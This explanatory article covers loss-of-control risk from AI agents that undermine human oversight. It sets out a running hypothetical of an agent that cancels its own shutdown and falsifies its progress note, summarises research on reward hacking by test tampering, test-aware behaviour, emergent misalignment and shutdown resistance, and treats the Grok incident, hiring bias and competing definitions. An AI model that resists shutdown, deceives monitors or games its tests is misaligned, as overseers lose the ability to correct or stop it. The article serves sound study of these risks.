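# Loss-of-control risk from AI systems that undermine human oversight

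## AI agents, human oversight and what it means to undermine it

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation has to be and on whether people could still regain control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this concern in the early decades of computing, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Recent advances in AI capabilities have revived the concern.

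In most failures of AI systems, the developers stay in control because someone can notice the fault and then repair the system or switch it off. Loss of control refers to cases where those remedies stop working. One possible cause is subversion, which is behaviour by an AI system that weakens people's oversight of it, such as deceiving its overseers, disabling a monitoring program or resisting shutdown. Most of these behaviours require some means of acting, which AI systems gained when developers began to build agents.

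### From chatbot to agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. In a simple chatbot, a user types a question, the model returns an answer, and nothing further happens unless a person acts on it. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or another program. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by the company that makes the Claude models, describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

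The model still only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the user gets a message.

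Suppose an analyst asks an agent at 4 p.m. to finish a sales report on a machine that an administrator has set to shut down at 6 p.m. The model requests a list of the files in the project folder, and the harness returns the names. The model then requests a spreadsheet, receives the figures, drafts a chapter, saves it, and continues with the next steps in the same way. One of the files is a maintenance notice that gives the time of the shutdown. At 5:50 p.m. a chapter is still missing. A chatbot in this position could only mention the shutdown in its reply. The agent has a command line on the machine, so it may be able to change the shutdown setting.

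Whether the agent could change that setting depends on what people have allowed. A permission is an authorization to use something in a given way. In Anthropic's products, users can mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Developers also run agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

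### Seeing, correcting and stopping

Oversight is the means by which people can see what an AI system does and correct or stop it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that, for systems classed as high-risk, the people in charge can monitor the system's operation, disregard, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

People usually rely on records to see what an agent is doing. The harness logs each command, and a monitor, meaning a person or program that reviews an AI system's actions or written reasoning for signs of trouble, checks the log. The agent with the sales report would undermine this ability if it moved the shutdown to midnight and then wrote in its progress note that it had left the machine's settings alone. It would undermine correction if the analyst noticed at five o'clock that it was using last year's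 prices and changed its instructions, but the agent restored the old ones and carried on. The plainest case is undermining people's ability to stop the agent, which would happen if it cancelled the six o'clock shutdown and the machine stayed on.

Correcting or stopping an AI agent depends on seeing what it has done. An administrator who reads a false report that nobody changed the settings has no reason to shut the agent down.

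An agent can object without undermining oversight. For example, it could write to the administrator at ten to six, explain that a chapter is missing and ask for another hour. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes how they should behave, permits strong disagreement through legitimate channels. But it rules out lying, sabotage, hiding from monitoring and any attempt to undermine the ability of the people responsible to adjust, correct, retrain or shut down the system.

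Some researchers want agents to actively support oversight as well as refrain from undermining it. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that developers should aim for "corrigible" agents, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions. Such an agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes over time. The third condition is the most demanding. An agent that found the shutdown timer broken and continued with its report would fail this condition, even though it had not subverted oversight.

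### When people let go

The cancelled shutdown is an example of active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines human control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight for any of a variety of reasons, according to the summary of usage in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). This could happen without the same agent breaking any rule, if it sent a polite request for more time every evening for six months. The administrator might read the first few requests and then approve the rest unread, until nobody could say what was running on that machine or why.

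Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Anthropic reports a version of this among its users, who sometimes stop paying attention to permission prompts when a task produces dozens of them. The company's coding agent addresses this by showing the whole plan once for approval, which reduces the number of prompts but also moves the user's attention away from individual steps.

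Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, develop the passive kind of loss of control further. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. If any part of that loop fails, people have lost some control, whether or not an AI system has gained any. By this definition, loss of control is already common and does not require very advanced AI. The definition helps locate where a failure began, but it also covers many events that have little to do with a system working against its overseers. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind.

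### Misalignment without malice

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A misaligned agent's errors serve what it is pursuing, whereas a plain malfunction serves no goal. Examples of malfunctions include a crash, or a misread time zone that makes the agent stop an hour early.

A single incident may not show which of the two has occurred, since a garbled command can cancel a shutdown as well as a deliberate one can. Repetition helps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split a model's error into two parts:

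error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The ratio of variance to total error is called "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, where the model errs in the same way every time, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. An agent that cancelled the shutdown in all 30 runs would score near 0, which would suggest misalignment. If it cancelled the shutdown once, deleted the draft once and sent the report to the wrong office once, the score would be high and malfunction would be the better guess.

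Ordinary training can produce misalignment, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In the first, developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In the second, the model learns the wrong general rule from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that its models may have picked up flawed values in training, possibly without being aware of it.

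Reward hacking belongs with the first route. It means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early example in a March 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A chess robot will have an internal register that counts its wins, and if its goal is to maximize that number, it can raise the number directly without playing chess.

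A flawed grader can also teach an agent to get around its overseers. Suppose developers train a report-writing agent on thousands of office tasks, and an automatic grader gives it a point whenever a complete report is in the folder by the deadline. The agent can earn the point by inventing figures for the last chapter. If the grader ignores the shutdown log, the agent can also earn it by keeping its machine running past a scheduled six o'clock shutdown and finishing the report at seven. The grader then scores resisting shutdown above honestly submitting a report with a chapter missing, even though nobody intended to reward that resistance.

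### The instrumental argument

A second reason to expect resistance applies even when the grader is not faulty. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, where "instrumental" means useful as a step towards something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) credits Omohundro's papers as the pioneering work.

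1. The agent has a goal that it has not yet reached, namely a finished report.
2. It is more likely to reach the goal if it is still running after six o'clock. The same holds for a wide range of other goals.
3. Staying on is therefore useful to the agent as a means, even if it places no value on its own existence.
4. An agent that can plan, and that has the tools to stay on, is therefore likely to avoid shutdown unless something counteracts the tendency.

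Bostrom extends the reasoning to correction. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent people from changing the goal. For example, if the analyst tells the agent to drop the report and draft a memo, the report won't be finished, so an agent with the goal of finishing it has a reason to resist the change. The argument doesn't assume that the agent is hostile or afraid, and it applies even to mundane goals.

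The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 4. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes may be one of them. Staying on would then serve one goal but conflict with another, so the conclusion follows only with a further assumption about how the agent weighs them. Thorstad mainly criticizes the use of the argument to predict human extinction, where the gap is wider because a catastrophe would set back a great many goals. But the point also applies to the office example, where an agent that gives enough weight to leaving the administrator in charge has no reason on balance to interfere with the timer.

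A 2024 proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad sets out, makes the argument formal. In it, an agent faces a shutdown button that someone will press with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can act to lower that probability to *f* or raise it to *h*. Thornley shows, from six assumptions, that an agent which prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably choose to lower the probability. (An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.) Suppose the chance of shutdown at six is 95 per cent if the agent leaves the timer alone and 5 per cent if it tampers. An agent whose preferences concern only the report will tamper. The proof depends heavily on the sixth assumption, that the agent ranks only the results and is indifferent to whether it has manipulated the button. If developers could train an agent to count tampering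 as bad in itself, the theorem would not apply to that agent.

In other formal work, Alexander Turner and colleagues reason about what most possible goals would favour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about most rearrangements of an agent's values reveal little about how that agent will behave.

### Whether present models have stable goals

All these versions assume an agent that holds a goal steadily enough to protect it, which current models may not do. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. In one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the data for the hardest questions were noisier. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit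 of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025, mostly on exam questions and coding problems with known answers, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to newer agents on long tasks.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instructed models in a simulated hedge fund to maximise profit, then sent them messages pressing them to favour low-emission companies instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the profit goal apart from minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed, several of them also strayed, and only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this across the various set-ups.

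I would not take much comfort from drift, and neither do the researchers who study it.

Menon and colleagues warn that an agent prone to drift may mistake a means for its main goal, and that one that resists drift may also resist correction. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the first problem in current agents, where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. In the running example, "keep the machine on" is such a subgoal, and an agent could keep pursuing it after losing track of the report.

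The argument also requires less stable goals than the objection implies. The report-writing agent has to keep one goal only from four o'clock until six. Unstable goals are a stronger objection to scenarios in which a system conceals an aim of its own for months. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides direct evidence on the shorter kind of task. It recorded shutdown resistance or related shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). Its seven test tasks include one in which an agent must submit its analyses before its machine goes out of service.

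## Grok's offensive posts in July 2025 and how subversion differs

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks for much of a day. Grok replies publicly when people tag it in a post, so other users could see these remarks. The failure was widely reported, but it involved no subversion.

Musk announced on Friday 4 July that Grok was much improved. By the next Tuesday it was calling itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game (NPR, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*). In one thread it claimed to identify a woman in a video screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas. It then pointed to the surname on the account it had tagged, Steinberg, and repeated stereotypes about Jews. When a user asked which historical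 figure could best deal with the supposed problem, Grok named Hitler. NPR found what appears to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the tagged account appeared to have no connection with the woman.

Users quickly noticed the posts. The founder of Gab, a platform popular with extremists, celebrated them, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI began deleting posts. The Associated Press (2025) reported in *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* that a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok on 9 July over vulgar remarks about the country's president and other public figures. Poland's digital minister said the same day that he would report the chatbot to the European Commission.

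### xAI's explanation

xAI apologized late on Friday 11 July and published an account of the cause. Engadget (2025), in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, quotes much of it, and a web page titled *groks instructies* reproduces the thread at greater length. The company traced the posts to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code upstream of the chatbot and left the language model itself alone, but it had the unintended effect of adding a block of outdated instructions to what Grok received.

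Engineers then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones produced the posts, and they blamed three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, a second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these in place, Grok went along with hateful threads when it should have refused.

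xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update. It deleted the added instructions, ran simulations of the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and introduced further monitoring and pre-release checks. It also said it would publish the chatbot's new system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation.

Earlier in the week, NPR had linked the behaviour to a weekend change in the system prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on the Tuesday. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant and too easy to manipulate. NPR's account and xAI's differ mainly on when the change happened and whether anyone at the company intended it. xAI's account rests on its own experiments, and it also reflects better on the company, because it implies that nobody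 chose those lines for that release. In both accounts, the cause was a set of written instructions that staff could read and delete.

Grok's own explanations of the posts were unreliable. It described the name "MechaHitler" as satire and attributed one of its posts to an earlier version of the model, although xAI's investigation found that the model was not the cause. Anyone who relied on these explanations would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. xAI's engineers could examine the instructions directly, so the wrong answers did not weaken their oversight.

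### Bias that nobody sees in a single output

Unlike an offensive post, which a reader can recognize on its own, a biased decision usually becomes visible only when someone compares it with many others. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real US job postings. For each posting, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate in the 24,024 pairs.

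The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names. In 953 pairs it advanced only the White-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

An earlier field experiment with human employers at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in the remaining 22,628 pairs, so a rejected applicant could not have told from the rejection that the model was biased.

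Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap in either direction. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how developers train models after the initial stage reversed the direction, but they did not test this, and their study included only one model from 2023. They also required one-word answers to short, artificial profiles, and a real screening product may behave differently.

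*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of pymetrics, a company that screened real job applicants by how they played a set of online games. Its software was a simpler classifier than a language model. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

US regulators generally treat a difference in selection rates as a sign of discrimination only if the ratio between them is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The US guidelines apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed the positions separately, 10.6 per cent of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. The failures don't show up when the positions are pooled, because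 the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

For example, suppose that 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The software recommends 70 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 40 Black and 60 White applicants for the finance job. The finance recommendations fail, with a ratio of 0.67. But when the two jobs are pooled, the software recommends 110 of 200 Black applicants and 120 of 200 White applicants, and the ratio of 0.92 passes.

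The bias therefore went unreported for years, although the software concealed nothing and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model it built. In Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers estimate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the software had recommended them at the same rate as the most favoured group.

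### How subversion differs

The report-writing agent that postponed its own shutdown and hid the change did far less damage than Grok or the hiring software. Its behaviour is treated separately because it hinders the people who would have to deal with it.

Anyone on X could see Grok's posts, but detecting the hiring bias required the records of many applicants, which outsiders rarely get. The records in both cases were accurate, so someone who analyzed them the right way could find the fault, even years later. The agent's progress note is false, so studying it more closely will not help an administrator, who needs a log that the agent could not alter.

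Developers could also correct the other two kinds of failure once they knew about them. xAI switched Grok off and removed the cause with a single deletion. Bias is harder to remove precisely. Across three OpenAI models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 points in favour of Black names, and then to no clear gap. Still, nothing in those models interfered with retraining, whereas an agent that restores its old instructions after an analyst changes them interferes with the correction itself.

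Copies of an AI system tend to fail together in all of these cases. Every reply that Grok posted on X was exposed to the same added instructions. pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would also be rejected at any other company using it. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendations, more than would be expected by chance if each employer had decided independently. Shared faults are particularly difficult to deal with in subversion because developers may use one copy of a model to monitor another. If both copies have the same tendency to mislead overseers, the monitoring copy may not report the other.

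Whether people can undo the harm has no simple answer for any of these failures. xAI deleted posts, but the name "MechaHitler" had already spread. About a week later, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that its newer model, Grok 4, had been searching the web when users asked for its surname and had picked up the meme. A person whom pymetrics's software rejected in 2019 cannot get that job now, although the records show who was affected. Some subversion is trivial to reverse; for example, an administrator can reset a shutdown timer in seconds. Reversal is harder when an agent has acted on other organizations' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an agent has falsified its log, people may not know what to reverse.

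### What a clean test can show

Testing works very well on software like pymetrics's because the same game results always produce the same score. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore rerun the models and calculate what every applicant would have received from every position. They found that each applicant would have received at least one recommendation, which nobody could have learned by watching real applications alone.

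Language models usually produce varying answers to the same question, so testers draw a sample and estimate how often the model fails. Suppose they check 10,000 outputs and find no failures. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If each output fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 10,000 are clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

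(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003

The bound is therefore about 3 failures in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would still fail about 300 times a day.

The calculation is also valid only if the system behaves in use as it does under test. xAI would have learned little about Grok's behavior on 8 July from a perfect score on 6 July, because the instructions changed in between. The company says it runs evaluations and adversarial tests before releasing changes to the chatbot, including tests against the range of personas found on X, but the update still caused the failure. Testers can address this gap by retesting the system after every change, with the exact instructions it will receive.

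Subversion could break the assumption in a way that more testing does not fix. An agent that behaves well whenever it detects a test, which some current models can do, could pass all 10,000 trials and then fail in half of its real tasks. A million trials would lower the calculated bound to 3 in a million, but that bound would still describe only the agent's behaviour under test.

### Emergent misalignment

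A model can also behave differently during a test without detecting the test. The evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad outputs leads it to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

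The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers gave no warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code about 80 per cent of the time. It also gave bad answers to about 20 per cent of questions unrelated to code, against 0 per cent for the original model, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, a summary of the *Nature* paper. Some of those answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans.

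Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and found no broad misbehaviour. This suggests the effect depends on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, since the code was insecure in both cases.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects produced broad misbehaviour. So did reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity that is strongest on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. They propose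 that the model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on bad answers in one field strengthens a character who would give bad answers in others.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues connects bad outputs to subversion. A model from OpenAI's o3-mini family learned reward hacking by training on programming problems with a grader that did not detect when it tampered with the tests of its code. By the end of training, it cheated about 80 per cent of the time. It scored 0 per cent on the main test for emergent misalignment, but a developer who ran only that test would have missed its tendency to subvert oversight. In scenarios where removing a safety check would help it reach its assigned objective, it sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model trained with a stricter grader.

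### Misbehaviour that depends on the question

Some of the original researchers have since shown that the problem can persist despite ordinary precautions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, as would happen if a few bad examples slipped into a large training set. With 20 per cent insecure code, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time and the later GPT-4.1 31.2 per cent of the time.

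In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

Testers could easily miss this. Suppose that one real conversation in a thousand involves fishing, that 8.7 per cent of those go wrong, and that no others do. The overall failure rate is then 0.87 in 10,000, and a random sample of 10,000 real conversations has about a 42 per cent chance of containing no failures. The upper bound of 3 in 10,000 from the sampling calculation would be correct for users as a whole, but the risk for someone who asks about fishing is 290 times that bound. Pooling conceals the problem, as it concealed the bias in the finance job, and a test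 set with no questions about fishing would never reveal it.

Researchers disagree about how easy emergent misalignment is to repair. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misbehaving GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, and found that models could then pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original code. The two teams used different repair data, but the later result is a reason to doubt any repair that developers have checked only with the standard questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure its models almost immediately. The researchers consider emergent misalignment as a whole more brittle than earlier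 work implied.

Models also vary widely in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of bad examples. They then measured eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

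shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 50 to 70 per cent, for example, has a shift of 0.4. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest averages, which is encouraging, but the researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. Ministral-3-14B became less capable during training, so some of its errors may reflect lost ability.

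Their results for insecure code are the most relevant to the comparison with bias. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on eight of Betley's original questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. A developer could therefore introduce bias while fine-tuning a model on code, and the usual test for emergent misalignment would not detect it. Together with the sabotage that Wang and colleagues found, these results show that flawed training on an unrelated task can lead to both biased output and subversion. They do not show that a biased model is likely to be subversive. Grok's posts, which xAI traced to its instructions, are not evidence of emergent misalignment.

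### The dispute over present and future harms

Some researchers object that concern about future AI systems escaping control draws effort away from helping people whom AI already harms. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this case in a March 2023 statement responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored actual ones, including worker exploitation, mass data taking and the concentration of power among a few people. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency and on holding companies accountable for the systems they build and deploy.

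The hiring study lends this objection some support. The bias it describes affected real applicants for years before independent researchers could measure it, whereas much of the evidence on subversion comes from laboratory tests.

The usual reply is that the two problems need different remedies, and that the remedies for one would not fix the other. To find bias in hiring, investigators need records of real decisions, broken down by job and by group, and a law that lets applicants challenge the result. Developers who want to stop an agent from cancelling its own shutdown need limits on what the agent can reach, logs it cannot edit, and a way to stop it that does not depend on its cooperation.

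This reply shows that neither kind of work can replace the other, but it does not settle how to divide money and staff between them. If anything, the need for separate remedies increases competition for resources. On the narrower question of public attention, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in survey experiments published in 2025 that people who read about existential risks from AI did not become less concerned about its immediate harms. The participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence of how governments or laboratories set their budgets.

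Both kinds of work need independent access. Bommasani and colleagues could publish their findings because their agreement with pymetrics did not let the company edit or veto the research, though their access to the data ended in December 2025. Outside investigators of a subversive agent would need the same independence from its developer, and records that the agent could not have changed.

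## How loss of control is defined and graded

The agent that postponed its own shutdown and then hid the change subverted its administrator's oversight. Whether the administrator also lost control of it depends on the definition, and the official definitions differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared them in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour. They found no shared meaning and warn that, without one, people may raise the alarm over minor faults and overlook early signs of serious trouble.

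Definitions of loss of control from other industries offered little help. In road safety, the term can mean that a car turns away from the path its driver intended, and in aviation, that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path. Either event can last a few seconds and end well, but most definitions for AI require something much more serious.

### Where the official definitions part

The broadest definition comes from a US bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios and threats to critical infrastructure. Under its definition, which Stix and colleagues quote in full, a scenario counts as loss of control if a system acts against its instructions, breaks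 its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without authorization, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals that nobody intended, or subverts oversight or shutdown. The definition also covers other unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes loss of control as risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

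*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the US research institute RAND, emphasizes consequences. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

The other two definitions come from international groups of experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes advanced AI systems that come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

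These definitions differ in how capable a system must be to fall under them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no minimum, and RAND's definition requires only that the AI be autonomous and general-purpose. The EU Code covers risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so its minimum rises as models improve. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, as its example of an advanced system. The 2026 edition dropped the example.

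Bengio and colleagues set the highest threshold for loss of control, though in their discussion rather than their definition. They wrote in February 2026 that to escape human control, a system would need substantially greater capabilities than those of the time, including the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures. In July the Singapore Consensus still judged current capabilities insufficient, but noted growing evidence for each of these abilities. Such a threshold is a forecast of what escape would require, and a definition that relied on one could go out of date quickly.

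The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* included "no clear path" to regaining control in its definition, as did the Singapore Consensus. Stix and colleagues pointed out that this phrase left open the case in which people can regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 wording includes that case. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats incidents where recovery is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible" as separate classes, because they call for different preparation. If recovery would be impossible, society has to invest beforehand in restricting what an AI system could attack. The EU Code mentions irreversibility only as something that can contribute to a systemic risk, and the bill and RAND's definition do not mention recovery.

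Definitions of loss of control differ most on whether deviating from instructions is enough. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, read literally, would include an agent that used American spelling after being told to use British. The words "harmful to humanity" might limit every item in the bill's definition, since the last item begins with "otherwise", but the grammar is ambiguous.

The EU Code's definition has a similar problem. It covers a model that cheats on a test, because its user cannot reliably direct such a model. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters did not mean to include such cases. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and a single cheating model meets neither condition. The Code's rules of interpretation support this reading, since they require readers to resolve doubts by looking at the severity of the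 harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating that their scenarios differ from present cases of AI behaving in unintended ways.

The Singapore Consensus covers passive as well as active loss of control, unlike the *International AI Safety Report*. It also covers people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and AI systems that gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

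### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify the term by examining what researchers describe when they write about losing control. They began with 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept a passage if it explained in detail how events would lead to an outcome and fitted at least one of the four definitions in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and the 2025 editions of the two international documents. This left 40 scenarios.

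Scenarios were compared by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more damage and by halting whatever it has already set off. If an agent started a chain of power failures, for example, persistence would cover the difficulty of stopping the agent and keeping the failures from spreading, but not the work of repairing the grid afterwards.

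Neither axis has an obvious unit, so the researchers used economic loss as a proxy for both. Disasters that hurt more people tend to cost more, and studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions link longer duration to greater losses. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios contained enough detail for an estimate in dollars. The researchers took half of these estimates from published figures for the same or a very similar event and made rough calculations for the rest.

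Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics and two the disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining four are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Because the losses range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, the graph uses a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

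A loss of $1 scores 0, and each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. The least costly of the 12 scenarios scores 71, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100.

The scale has three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it easily at little or no cost. One example is OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without asking after a user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
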